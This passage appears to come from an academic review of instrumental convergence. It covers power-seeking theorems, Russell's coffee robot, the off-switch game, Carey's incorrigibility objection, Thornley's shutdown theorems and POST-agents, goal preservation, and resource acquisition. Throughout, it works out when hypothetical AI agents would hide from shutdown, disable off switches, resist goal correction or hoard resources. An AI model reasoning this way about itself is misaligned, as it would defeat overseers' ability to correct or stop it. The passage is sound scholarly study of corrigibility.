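Turner has since become much more sceptical about applying the original theorems to trained systems. In 2023, Turner wrote that the theorems were correct in their narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, because they give an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training. As Turner and Tadepalli explain, a reward is a signal that changes the network, and the network need not end up trying to get rewards. So we may learn little about a trained system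 by working out what an optimal agent would do with the same reward function. Turner still thought the theorems could help us understand an agent that plans with its own utility function, but to apply them to a trained system, we would first have to show that it has one.

### Dreamland and the old lady

Thorstad uses Dreamland, his network of sheep-counting states, to object to any argument from the number of options. Suppose a Dreamland of a hundred states replaces the off state in the two-room example. If all the rewards are still independent draws, a very patient agent has about a 97% chance of going to Dreamland, compared with 24% for the off state.

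If defenders of the theorems accept this, then giving agents a Dreamland to go to would be an easy way to make them harmless. If they reply instead that the states are all much alike, they give up the argument from numbers. If all hundred states were worth the same to the agent, its chance of going to Dreamland would fall back to 24%.

Defenders' best reply is to accept that the states are alike and say more about what agents want. An agent that wants to deliver a parcel or make paperclips can't do either in Dreamland, however many states there are, so it needs to stay where it can affect the things it cares about. But this reply relies on an assumption about goals, as the argument about the lever and the dial did.

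Thorstad also doubts that rearranging an agent's values tells us much about the agent. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange these numbers, 18 make a crime his favourite option, and adding more crimes to the list would raise the proportion. But he acts on the values he actually has, so it isn't a matter of luck that he is not a criminal. Similarly, an AI system that can learn values and is trained reasonably, though imperfectly, need not be lucky to have good ones.

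Turner and colleagues accept that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to choose a good reward function. Krakovna and Kramar's work suggests a stronger reply. We can explain why Thorstad wouldn't rob the old lady by what he has learned about cases like hers. But in a situation unlike anything in an agent's training, many goals may fit everything it has learned, and we can't tell which one it has from its good behaviour so far.

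This is a good reason not to trust an agent's record too far, but it doesn't make all those goals equally likely. When the coin moved, the CoinRun agent still went to the end of the level, as it always had, rather than acting as if it had drawn new values at random. Counting the goals that fit an agent's record can show what training has failed to rule out, but we can't estimate how probable each goal is without knowing how agents extend what they have learned to new cases.

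### The cost of a long menu

Kreps assumed that a longer menu is never worse. Gallow notes that a longer menu takes longer to choose from, so an agent can reasonably prefer a shorter list that someone has selected for it. Having more options than others can also cause resentment.

Suppose again that each option is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, and that the agent has to examine an option to learn its value. The best of n options is worth n/(n + 1) on average, so a second option adds 1/6 and a tenth adds only 1/110. If each examination subtracts 0.01 from the value the agent ends up with, and the agent decides in advance how many options to examine, it should examine nine, which leaves it with 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81 on average. If it had to examine a hundred, the examinations would subtract 1 in total, slightly more than the best option is worth on average.

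The agent can examine nine options and ignore the rest, so a long menu does no harm if ignoring options takes no effort. But the other 91 options do the agent no good either, so it has no reason to give anything up to keep them. A more capable agent might need less effort to examine each option and so have a use for more of them. If examining each option reduced the agent's payoff by 0.001, it should examine 31.

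The agent must also be able to find the options it has. Turner and colleagues observe that some series of actions would lead you to pick the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. For agents with limited abilities, they suggest measuring power by the best course of action the agent knows about. On that measure, an agent can have more power in a place with a few options it understands than in a place with many it would never discover.

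### Russian roulette

Gallow describes a case in which keeping choices open conflicts with staying alive. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. If her desires are chosen at random, she is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because only playing can lead to further choices.

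Suppose she can play at most four times. She then has five plans: take the safe option immediately, or stop after one, two, three or four rounds. If she is equally likely to adopt each plan, she has an 80% chance of starting by playing and about a 28% chance of dying overall, even though taking the safe option immediately would guarantee her survival.

A defender of convergence can reply that this happens only because the safe option leaves Sia alive but with nothing left to decide. Suppose instead that she faced the same choice again the day after playing safe. She would then have all the later choices that a lucky round of roulette could give her, without the risk of losing them. With random desires, she would now be more likely to play safe. Most real dangers are more like this second version, because an agent that avoids them usually goes on to make other choices.

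## Staying in operation

An agent can't make further choices once it has stopped working. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explained why this would matter to a robot that fetches coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If the robot wants to deliver the coffee and couldn't do so after someone switched it off, it has an instrumental reason to stay on, even if it doesn't fear death or value its own existence.

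Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use Russell's line in *The Off-Switch Game* to answer people who thought an AI system would resist being switched off only if somebody programmed it to preserve itself. Bostrom likewise thinks that agents with no final desire to survive would often care about surviving if their goals extend some way into the future. The theorems of Turner and colleagues, in which shutdown closes off an agent's other options, support a similar conclusion for patient agents.

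The argument needs the robot to have three beliefs: that the coffee hasn't arrived yet, that nobody else will deliver it as well, and that its own further work will help. Let p be the chance that the coffee arrives if the robot stays on, r the chance that it arrives if someone switches the robot off, and v the value of the coffee to the robot. If resisting would raise the robot's chance of staying on by s, at a cost of c, then resisting is better than not resisting only if:

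s × (p − r) × v > c

Suppose the coffee is worth 10 units of utility to the robot, and someone is on the way to switch the robot off. Hiding would raise its chance of staying on by 0.5 but reduce its utility by 1 unit.

| What the robot believes | p | r | Gain from hiding, before the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else is likely to bring the coffee | 0.95 | 0.05 | 4.5 |
| The coffee is on a trolley rolling towards the desk | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.1 |
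| A newer robot will take over | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| A newer robot will take over, and its own gripper is faulty | 0.40 | 0.90 | −2.5 |

The agent should hide only in the first case. In the last case it should want to be switched off, because it would probably spill the coffee if it stayed on.

The successor could be a copy of the robot. Bostrom points out that software agents can duplicate themselves, so they may have little reason to preserve any particular body or running program, as long as something with their goal carries on. Some goals can never be completed. An agent that makes paperclips can always make more, so it will never lose its reason to survive by finishing its work.

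Some agents would rather shut down than keep operating. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a model from 2016 in which an agent gets a negative reward in every state except shutdown, where it gets zero. The agent shuts down immediately if it can, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

### No time for self-protection

Even an agent that needs to survive may have no reason to do much to protect itself. Gallow describes an agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Developing technology or hoarding resources would delay the milk, and so would most ways of protecting itself.

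Suppose the milk is worth 100 to the agent, minus 1 for every minute you wait, and the trip takes 20 minutes. There is a 1% chance that someone will switch the agent off on the way and you will get no milk. If the agent sets out at once, its expected value is 0.99 × 80 = 79.2. If it first spends five minutes fitting a guard over its switch, it removes the risk, but the delay reduces the value of the milk to 75. The agent should therefore fit the guard only if the risk is more than 6.25%. Once you have the milk, the agent has no further use for the guard.

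In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) applies his point about agents with several goals to survival, which may conflict with an agent's other goals, such as respecting what people want. Thorstad adds that Russell's argument supports predictions of catastrophe only if agents would resist shutdown even when continuing to operate would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. Many final goals would be much harder to achieve after such a catastrophe. That isn't true for an agent that only wants paperclips and can make them without us, but Russell's argument would then depend on the agent having that sort of goal.

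### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot that wants to do whatever is best for its *principal*, the person it works for, but isn't sure what that is. In their off-switch game, the robot has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan without giving her a chance to stop it, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer to her by telling her the plan and letting her either allow it or switch the robot off.

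Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to her, and she can tell which. The options are worth:

- acting at once: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

The robot should defer to its principal. She lets it go ahead only if its plan is good for her and switches it off only if the plan is bad, so the robot gets what it wants either way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem about free information. The principal's decision is useful to the robot for the same reason that a passer-by's answer was useful to our courier.

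Now suppose that she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is then worth:

0.5 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.5 × e × (−6) = 5 − 8e

Acting at once is better than deferring only if e is more than 0.375. If she is wrong half the time, her decision is no better than a coin toss, and deferring is worth 1, halfway between the values of acting at once and switching off. Lightning that might disable the robot is just as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one, so the robot has no reason to let a strike determine whether it acts.

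The same desire can therefore support opposite subgoals. A robot that wants what is best for its principal should keep its off switch working if it thinks she is wrong a fifth of the time, but disable the switch if it thinks she is wrong half the time. We would sometimes want it to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the child an off switch.

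Designers can't solve the problem just by making the robot less sure of itself. In the same paper's simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence warranted had a stronger incentive to defer, but it also did less good for its principal. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When the robot becomes more certain

A robot that learns what its principal wants will have less reason to defer to her. Here is how the numbers change as it becomes more confident that the plan is good:

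| Chance that the plan is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which it should act at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 | 37.5% |
| 90% | 8.4 | 9 | 6.25% |
| 99% | 9.84 | 9.9 | 0.6% |

When the robot is 99% sure, it should bypass a person who is wrong only one time in a hundred. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

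The robot may also have other ways to learn what the principal wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it might then disable its switch, learn more, and decide for itself. Suppose the principal is wrong 20% of the time, so deferring to her is worth 3.4. If the robot could study her diary and then judge the plan with a 5% chance of error, deciding for itself would be worth 4.6. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers robots and people who each know things the other doesn't. It notes that earlier work found new incentives to avoid shutdown when robots and people interact repeatedly.

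This is a problem only if the robot's confidence is unjustified. If the plan really has a 99% chance of being good, acting at once is worth 9.84 to the principal, while deferring to her is worth only 9.80 because she errs 1% of the time.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, presses this objection. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.) Carey imagines a robot that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a one in ten chance that the programmers have made a sign error, which leads the robot to count the −50 as +54. A robot with this error never expects less than 2 from the risky action, so it takes it whatever anyone says. Even if the person gives the best possible instructions, the expected value of using the robot is:

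0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

Giving her the option of telling the robot to shut down doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores her.

Carey notes that a mistaken *prior*, the probabilities the robot starts with, can cause the same problem. Suppose our robot is 99% sure that a plan is good when the real chance is 50%, and its principal is wrong 1% of the time. The robot acts at once and gets her 2 on average, when deferring would have got her 4.92. If she managed to tell it to stop before it acted, its confidence would fall to 50%, but it would still expect acting to be worth 2, so it would go ahead if it could.

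One remedy is to program the robot to obey any shutdown command, whatever it has worked out about her wishes. In Carey's example, this makes the robot worth using again, with an expected value of 0.9. But a faulty robot may avoid the situations where the command works. The designers could also give the robot a reward for shutting down equal to what it expected to get by continuing. It would then have no reason to avoid shutdown, but no reason to allow it either, so even a small advantage, such as another use for the button's parts, could lead it to prevent shutdown.

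Carey accepts that the theorems about the off-switch game are correct if the robot's probabilities are correct. But we want an off switch for the cases where everything else has gone wrong, and that may include the robot's understanding of what we want.

### The shutdown problem

In "Corrigibility" (2015), Nate Soares and three colleagues asked whether we can design an agent that would let us switch it off even if it had the wrong goals. They wanted an agent that would tolerate or help with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, wouldn't deceive or manipulate them, would tend to repair broken safety measures, and would preserve their control over it as it developed.

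*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) concentrates on the narrower task of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why this is difficult.

The first is that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. Among other things, the agent must think at least one step ahead, prefer better chances of getting what it prefers, and care about interfering with the button only for its effects.

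So we might want an agent with no preference about the button. The second theorem shows why this is hard if the agent's preferences are complete, so that it can rank any two options. Suppose an agent discovers between zero and five facts for us, in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when comparing lives of the same length. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short life and two in a long one, it must then prefer three in a long life to three in a short one. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent between the two lives in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to interfere with the button.

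The third theorem concerns patience. Suppose the agent would give up one fact today to discover three more tomorrow, so it prefers five facts today and seven tomorrow to six today and four tomorrow. If it likes six and four at least as much as six followed by shutdown, it must also prefer five and seven to six followed by shutdown. It would therefore give up a fact today to avoid shutdown tomorrow. If it instead prefers six followed by shutdown to six and four, similar reasoning shows that it would sometimes give up facts to *be* shut down, and in both cases more patient agents will give up more.

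Thorstad doubts that we can learn much from the first theorem about how an agent would react if we *asked* it to shut down. His dog would like to eat something disgusting on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down may similarly change what an agent prefers. The request is evidence that continuing to operate would be harmful, as in the off-switch game, and an agent that respects our wishes will care about the difference between ignoring a request and never having received one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models such a request by having the person tell the robot both whether she wants it to shut down and what else she prefers.

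Thornley considered training agents to dislike interfering with the button, but didn't think we could be confident that the dislike would be strong and general enough. Thorstad replies that we would need this training only if the agent were already inclined to ignore our wishes, and that an agent can be far from perfectly obedient and still be unwilling to cause a catastrophe after an urgent warning. That is a good reason not to treat the theorem as a prediction. But Carey's faulty robot wouldn't take the warning as a reason to stop, and we can't assume that an agent understands our requests when we are designing a safeguard in case it doesn't.

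### An agent that doesn't mind when it stops

Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to give up completeness by training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. (POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories".) Such an agent might prefer five paperclips to four when both lives are short or both are long. But it would have no preference between a short life and a long one, however many paperclips each contains, and would choose between them at random.

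An agent can rarely be sure how long it will last, so it has to choose between different odds of a short life and a long one. Thornley argues that a competent agent won't give anything up to change the odds between outcomes when it has no preference between them. If an ice cream shop spins a wheel to pick your flavour, and you have no preference among the flavours, you won't bribe the owner to make pistachio more likely.

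Suppose an agent that wants paperclips can either let us shut it down or resist. Resisting would use up the resources needed to make one paperclip, but would make an early shutdown much less likely.

| Option | Paperclips if it stops early | Paperclips if it stops late | Chance of stopping late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

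An agent that maximised its expected number of paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown gets it one more paperclip whether it stops early or late, so it allows shutdown even though its only goal is still to make paperclips. The proposal is attractive because we don't have to give the agent the right goals first.

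Thornley's agent can still plan ahead. Suppose it works for a user and can either earn her $1 now or invest, which earns her nothing now and $3 later if the agent is still running. Under some further conditions, the agent acts as if it couldn't affect how long it will run, and gives each possible length equal weight. Taking the money now earns $1 whether the agent is shut down early or keeps running, for a score of 1 + 1 = 2. Investing earns nothing in the first case and $3 in the second, for a score of 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

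The argument depends on resistance using some of the agent's resources in each case. Thornley thinks it almost always does, because the agent can't use the same time and energy to make paperclips. But an agent might block shutdown without diverting any resources, if the best place for its factory happened to be on top of the shutdown button. Thornley suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident. The agent might also build other agents that resist shutdown, though Thornley expects it to find copying itself easier, and the copies would be neutral too.

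The case is harder when the agent would learn something from resisting successfully. Suppose that surviving after it resisted would show that it was powerful enough to make ten paperclips. If it resisted, it would then get 0 if it stopped early and 10 if it stopped late, compared with 1 and 3 if it allowed shutdown. With equal weights, resisting scores 10 and allowing shutdown scores 4, so the agent resists.

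Thornley replies that surviving after hardly any effort would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would hardly try and would probably fail. In Thornley's example, the effort raises the agent's chance of stopping late only from 10% to 10.01%. This is reassuring if resisting us takes a lot of effort, but less so if the agent is so much more capable than we are that a small effort would be enough. Thornley also expects such cases to matter less as the agent becomes surer of its own power, and points out that surviving *without* resisting would be good news too, because it would suggest that people were willing to let the agent continue.

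### What neutrality costs

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents in this way. The agents move around a grid collecting coins, and can press a button that makes the game last longer. The training rewards them both for collecting as many coins as they can in whatever time they have and for varying how long the game lasts. Thorstad reports that the agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

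Thorstad objects that an agent can do both almost perfectly and still collect far fewer coins than it could. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers a hundred. An ordinary agent presses the button for the long game and collects a hundred, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time and averages 50.5. We can make the loss as large as we like by adding coins to the long game. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss.

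Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who doesn't pay his taxes because he would be better off keeping the money whether or not he goes to jail. He ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had anticipated this kind of objection. The tax dodger makes a mistake because he would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. The neutral agent has no such preference for a longer life with more paperclips, so it isn't getting less of what it wants.

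This answers the charge that the agent is irrational, but not the complaint that it is less useful to us, since we may well prefer the long game with a hundred coins. And if being destroyed in an accident counts as shutdown, an agent that won't give anything up to avoid shutdown won't give anything up to avoid such accidents either. On its way to fetch your milk, it would wait at a red light only if it had some reason other than saving itself from a lorry, such as concern for the driver.

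## Keeping one's present goals

An agent can keep operating but stop working towards its goal because it has come to want something else. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. If the agent foresees this, its love of books gives it a reason to prevent the change.

This is the argument behind goal-content integrity on Bostrom's list. He applies it only to final goals, since an agent should drop a subgoal as soon as it finds a better way to achieve its final goals. He thinks that for software agents, which can copy themselves, keeping the same final goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival. Such an agent has reason to mind if all its copies start pursuing different final goals.

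The argument assumes that the agent judges the change by the goals it has *now*. It might be glad of the change once it had become a book-burner, but that gives it no reason to become one while it still loves books. How hard it should resist depends on how much the change would set back its present goal. Suppose it expects to save 900 books if it keeps its goal and 100 if the arsonist changes it. It should be willing to sacrifice up to 800 books to stop him. A milder change might make it care about magazines as well, which would take up some of its time and leave it saving 880 books. If preventing that change meant losing more than 20 books, it should let the change happen.

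### Which goals judge the change?

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into a theorem and found that the argument fails for some kinds of agent. In their example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the highest possible score.

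Suppose each win is worth 1, and the agent expects to win 80 of its next 100 games if it leaves its utility function alone. If it makes the replacement it will stop trying, and win only 20. Whether it makes the replacement depends on how it evaluates the future:

| Type of agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | By its present goal, expecting to act on whatever goal it has later | 80 | 20 |
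| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have at the time | 80 | 100 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, expecting to go on playing as it does now | 80 | 80 |

The realistic agent keeps its goal, the hedonistic agent replaces it, and the ignorant agent may do either. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent will change itself only in ways that leave it acting just as well by the standards of its original goal. It may still let its goals change in ways that will never affect what it does. The theorem also doesn't rule out cheating, so an agent that wants the reward for winning at chess might alter the chess program to give it the reward without a win.

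The realistic agent will resist its designers if they gave it the wrong goal and want to correct it. If they planned for its utility function to change as it learned what people want, the agent would have a reason to stop the learning. The robot in the off-switch game avoids this particular problem because its final goal is always to do what is best for its principal, and learning changes only its beliefs about what that is.

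### Gallow's four worlds

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's goals don't concern the change itself. Gallow drops this assumption. His example is Sia, a superintelligent agent with unknown desires. She first decides whether to keep her desires or change them, and then chooses between two prizes, a and b. She knows that the new desires would lead her to choose a.

Suppose first that she cares only about which prize she gets. If she now prefers a, she will get it whether or not she changes her desires, so she is indifferent. If she prefers b, she will get it only if she keeps her desires. So she never prefers to change them, and half the time she prefers to keep them.

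If she may also care about whether her desires change, there are four worlds to consider:

- she keeps her desires and gets a
- she keeps her desires and gets b
- she changes her desires and gets a
- she changes her desires and gets b

She can't reach the last of these, because with the new desires she would choose a. If she keeps her desires, she will get whichever of the first two worlds she likes better. So she will change her desires only if she likes "change and get a" better than both of those worlds. If her values for the worlds are independent and have the same distribution, each of the three worlds she can reach is equally likely to be her favourite, so she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. Gallow says only that she is more than 50% likely to keep them.

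Keeping her desires has the advantage because it leaves her with a choice that she will make according to her present desires, much as waiting did in *Take or Wait*. Her chance of keeping her desires would be 90% with nine prizes rather than two, and 50% with only one.

Sia may not know what the new desires would lead her to choose. If she thinks they would make her equally likely to pick either prize, changing her desires is like letting a coin flip decide between tea and coffee. If values follow a bell curve, she has about a 30% chance of making the change, the same as her chance of choosing the coin flip.

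This result is less fragile than some of Gallow's others because it doesn't rely heavily on independent values. Suppose Sia cares a lot about the prize and only slightly about the change. Half the time she prefers b and keeps her desires. The other half she would get a either way, so she decides by her slight feelings about the change, which are equally likely to favour either option. That gives her a 75% chance of keeping her desires. If she cares far more about the change than about the prizes, the chance falls towards 50%.

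Gallow calls desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. He expects the same tendency in many other decisions, though he cannot say how common those decisions are. He also notes that an agent with this tendency may be unlikely to let us shut it down to change its desires. But Bostrom's argument might lead us to expect that a rational agent would almost never change its desires, and a one in three chance is high by comparison. The chance is this high because a randomly chosen Sia is as likely to welcome a change of desires for its own sake as to dislike it. To predict more confidently that an agent will keep its goals, we need to know that it cares mainly about things other than its own desires, such as books or paperclips.

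### When another goal would serve better

Even an agent that cares only about paperclips may do best by ceasing to care about them, because an agent can stop *trying* to get something and end up with more of it. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* argues, to the contrary, that if an agent is fixated on maximising its utility function and intelligent enough to predict that an action would alter that function, it will never take the action, because it would then no longer maximise the original function.

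In Gallow's example, Sia has two buttons in front of her, and her only goal is to press the left one as many times as possible. Pressing the left button changes her goal to pressing the right one as many times as possible, and pressing the right button changes it back. If she has ten presses and alternates between the buttons, she will press the left one five times. She can keep her present goal only by never pressing the left button, and then she would not achieve it at all.

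Other agents can also make it worthwhile for an agent to change its goals. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a paperclip maximiser that considers switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems. It judges each goal by how many paperclips would result, so it would normally keep the one it has. But suppose a more powerful AI kidnaps it and orders it to switch. If the kidnapper will allow a thousand paperclips to exist after a switch and none otherwise, the maximiser should switch.

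Less dramatically, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) suggests that an agent might adopt the goal of honouring its contracts so that others will make deals with it. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a related case, in which an agent comes to value retaliation for its own sake and lets others see this, so that they will be afraid to harm it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) considers agents that change their goals to resist blackmail.

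Suppose a blackmailer is about to threaten to destroy 50 paperclips unless an agent hands over 10. An agent that wants only paperclips will pay. If it first acquires an overriding hatred of giving in to blackmail, and the blackmailer knows this, he has nothing to gain from the threat. But if he doesn't know, he will make his threat, the agent will refuse, and 50 paperclips will be lost. Let q be the chance that he finds out about the new goal in time. The agent should acquire the hatred only if:

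(1 − q) × 50 < 10

So q has to be more than 80%. The agent must also lack an easier way to deter the blackmailer. A resolute agent could plan to refuse and stick to its plan without changing what it wants, though it would still have to convince him that it was resolute.

The theorem about realistic agents doesn't cover these cases. It assumes that an agent can change its goals independently of whatever else it does, which Sia can't do with her buttons. It also assumes that nothing outside the agent responds to the change, but the kidnapper and the blackmailer both do.

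Bostrom adds reasons for changing goals that don't involve threats or bargains. An agent might want to become compassionate as an end in itself. If storing a complicated goal uses a lot of memory, the agent might delete the parts it is unlikely ever to need. People who decide to have a child often expect to value the child for its own sake later, even if they don't particularly like children now.

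### The timing problem

In all these cases, the agent's present goals still determine whether it should change them. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) make a more basic objection in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, arguing that an agent that abandons a goal need not be making an instrumental mistake, even if doing so serves nothing it now wants.

They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. An ends-rational agent might have reasons to keep or give up a particular goal. But the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to hold whatever an agent's final goals are, so its defenders can appeal only to means-rationality.

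In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and wakes up no longer wanting to paint the wall, so she never finishes it.

On the first day she wanted a blue wall and worked on it. On the second day she did nothing about the wall, which was a failure by the standard of her earlier goal, but she no longer had that goal. Southan, Ward and Semler conclude that she was not irrational on either day, because she never failed to take a required means to a goal she had at the time.

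This resembles the wide-scope reading of means-end coherence. Just as the ambitious ruler could satisfy the requirement by giving up his ambition, Marian needn't intend to finish the wall if she stops intending it to be blue.

But the wide-scope reading doesn't excuse everything Marian does. On the first evening she still intends the wall to be blue, believes that pressing the button is necessary, and doesn't intend to press it. Both readings forbid that combination. She could become coherent by giving up her goal immediately, but the fact that it will be gone by morning doesn't excuse her that evening. The wide-scope reading therefore helps an agent that drops its goal as soon as it decides to, but not one that keeps its goal for now and arranges to lose it later.

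### The moment of choice

Southan, Ward and Semler call this reply the delay objection. They accept that Marian would normally be irrational if she deprived herself of something she would need the next day. If she threw away her brushes, for instance, she would wake up wanting a blue wall but unable to paint it. They think giving up the goal itself is different, because there will then be no time at which she has the goal and has failed to achieve it.

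One critic answered that Marian is irrational if she doesn't take a means she believes is necessary for what she wants, and that she makes this mistake when she decides to leave the button alone. Failing to achieve a goal isn't what makes someone irrational, since Marian could do everything right and still fail because it rained on the wet paint. This seems right. It shouldn't matter when the damage appears if she can already see that it will happen.

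Expected utility makes the point more sharply. Suppose a blue wall is worth 10 to Marian, pressing the button costs her 1, and she has a 90% chance of finishing if she keeps her goal. Then:

- pressing the button: 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8
- leaving it alone: 0

An agent that maximises expected utility by its present goals will press the button. It cannot avoid this by giving up the goal, as a wide-scope requirement would allow, because it evaluates that option by its present values too.

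A defender of the timing problem can say that Marian may look ahead with her present goal in mind and still treat an unpainted wall as irrelevant in any future where she no longer cares about it. But then her goal is something like *the wall being blue if I still want it to be*, rather than simply the wall being blue, and we have to decide what an outcome is worth to her if she stops wanting a blue wall.

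Suppose we give such outcomes a value of 0 and ignore the small disutility of pressing the button. If finishing is worth 10 and failing is worth 0, keeping the goal is worth 9 and losing it is worth 0, so she should keep it. If finishing is worth 0 and failing is worth −10, keeping the goal is worth −1 and losing it is worth 0, so she should let it go. For an ordinary agent these would be the same preferences on two scales, but for her they lead to opposite choices, so we can't predict what she will do just from knowing that she wants the wall to be blue.

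### What it takes to have a goal

Other critics think the example describes something that isn't quite a goal. If an employee says his goal is to finish a report, but he would make no effort to stop himself losing interest in it tonight, his boss may reasonably doubt that he has the goal. On this view, having a goal includes being disposed to bring about a future in which it is achieved, and an agent with that disposition will usually protect the goal.

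One of the paper's authors prefers a broader definition, on which a final goal is anything an agent pursues for its own sake. Some people hold their goals in a way that makes them want to keep them. Gandhi, for example, would presumably have refused a pill that made him willing to murder. But the convergence thesis is meant to cover minds very unlike ours, so we shouldn't assume every agent would be attached to its goals in this way.

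The broader definition of "goal" seems reasonable, but it makes the dispute partly about what the word means. Agents with goals in the narrower sense do tend to protect them, and we have to ask which agents have such goals. If we use the broader sense, we have to ask which goals include an interest in the future.

The authors accept that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, so keeping it can be rational and usually is. They deny only that means-rationality *requires* agents to keep their goals, and they don't claim that agents will abandon them. They also allow that there may be other reasons to expect an agent to keep its goals, such as the way its designers built it.

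The two sides agree that Marian does nothing wrong on the second day, and that pressing the button would have made a blue wall more likely. They disagree about the first evening. Her critics think that because she wants a blue wall that evening, she must treat the wall being left unpainted as a reason to press the button. Southan, Ward and Semler think she may disregard this, because she won't want a blue wall by the time the painting stops.

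This disagreement doesn't change what we should predict if we already know that an agent maximises expected utility by its current goals, and that those goals concern the future. The agent will protect its goals whenever the expected gain, by those goals, is greater than the expected loss. Southan, Ward and Semler can accept that prediction and say that it follows from how the agent evaluates the future, and that means-rationality doesn't require an agent to evaluate the future that way.

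If Southan, Ward and Semler are right, we can't predict whether an agent would press the button just from knowing that it is good at finding means to whatever ends it has at the time. We would also have to find out whether it cares about times when its goal will be gone, and its success with long projects wouldn't show this. Marian could plan a year of painting, order the paint in advance and lock up her brushes every night, and nobody would learn that she didn't mind losing her goal until something threatened to take it away.

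## Acquiring resources

Marian has no use for more paint than one wall needs, but an agent that computes digits of π could always use another computer and more electricity to run it. Bostrom argues that in many situations such an agent would have an instrumental reason to acquire unlimited physical resources, and he counts human beings among those resources.

Bostrom thinks a superintelligent system with no rivals would still have reason to acquire more resources than it needs to run its own mind, even without the desire for status and influence that often leads people to accumulate wealth. With mature technology, an agent could use matter and energy for almost any purpose, including making backups of itself and strengthening its defences. It could also gather resources easily from a large part of the observable universe, because it would only have to build the first of a line of self-copying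 space probes. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to protect that planet and to plan what to do with it. Bostrom allows that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent without such technology, and that competitors may already have taken everything by the time a late starter begins.

### Extreme resources rather than what?

Sharadin sets out Bostrom's argument as two premises and a conclusion:

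1. A superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to seek extreme amounts of physical resources if and only if doing so promotes one of its goals.
2. Seeking extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal such an agent could have.
3. So a superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to seek extreme amounts of physical resources, almost whatever its goals are.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and nearly everyone accepts the first, so the argument depends on the second. That premise can look obvious because energy is useful for most things, and an agent can trade whatever energy it doesn't need. On Sharadin's view, whether the premise is true depends on what the agent would do instead of seeking extreme resources, because an act promotes a goal only in comparison with another act.

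Sharadin shows why this matters with a man called Brett. Suppose someone warns you that Brett has a reason to cook and eat people, almost regardless of what he wants, because he is more likely to get what he wants if he eats people than if he eats poison. That comparison is true, but it shows only that Brett has a reason to eat people *rather than poison*, a qualification missing from the warning. It gives you no reason to avoid him unless people and poison are the only things he can eat.

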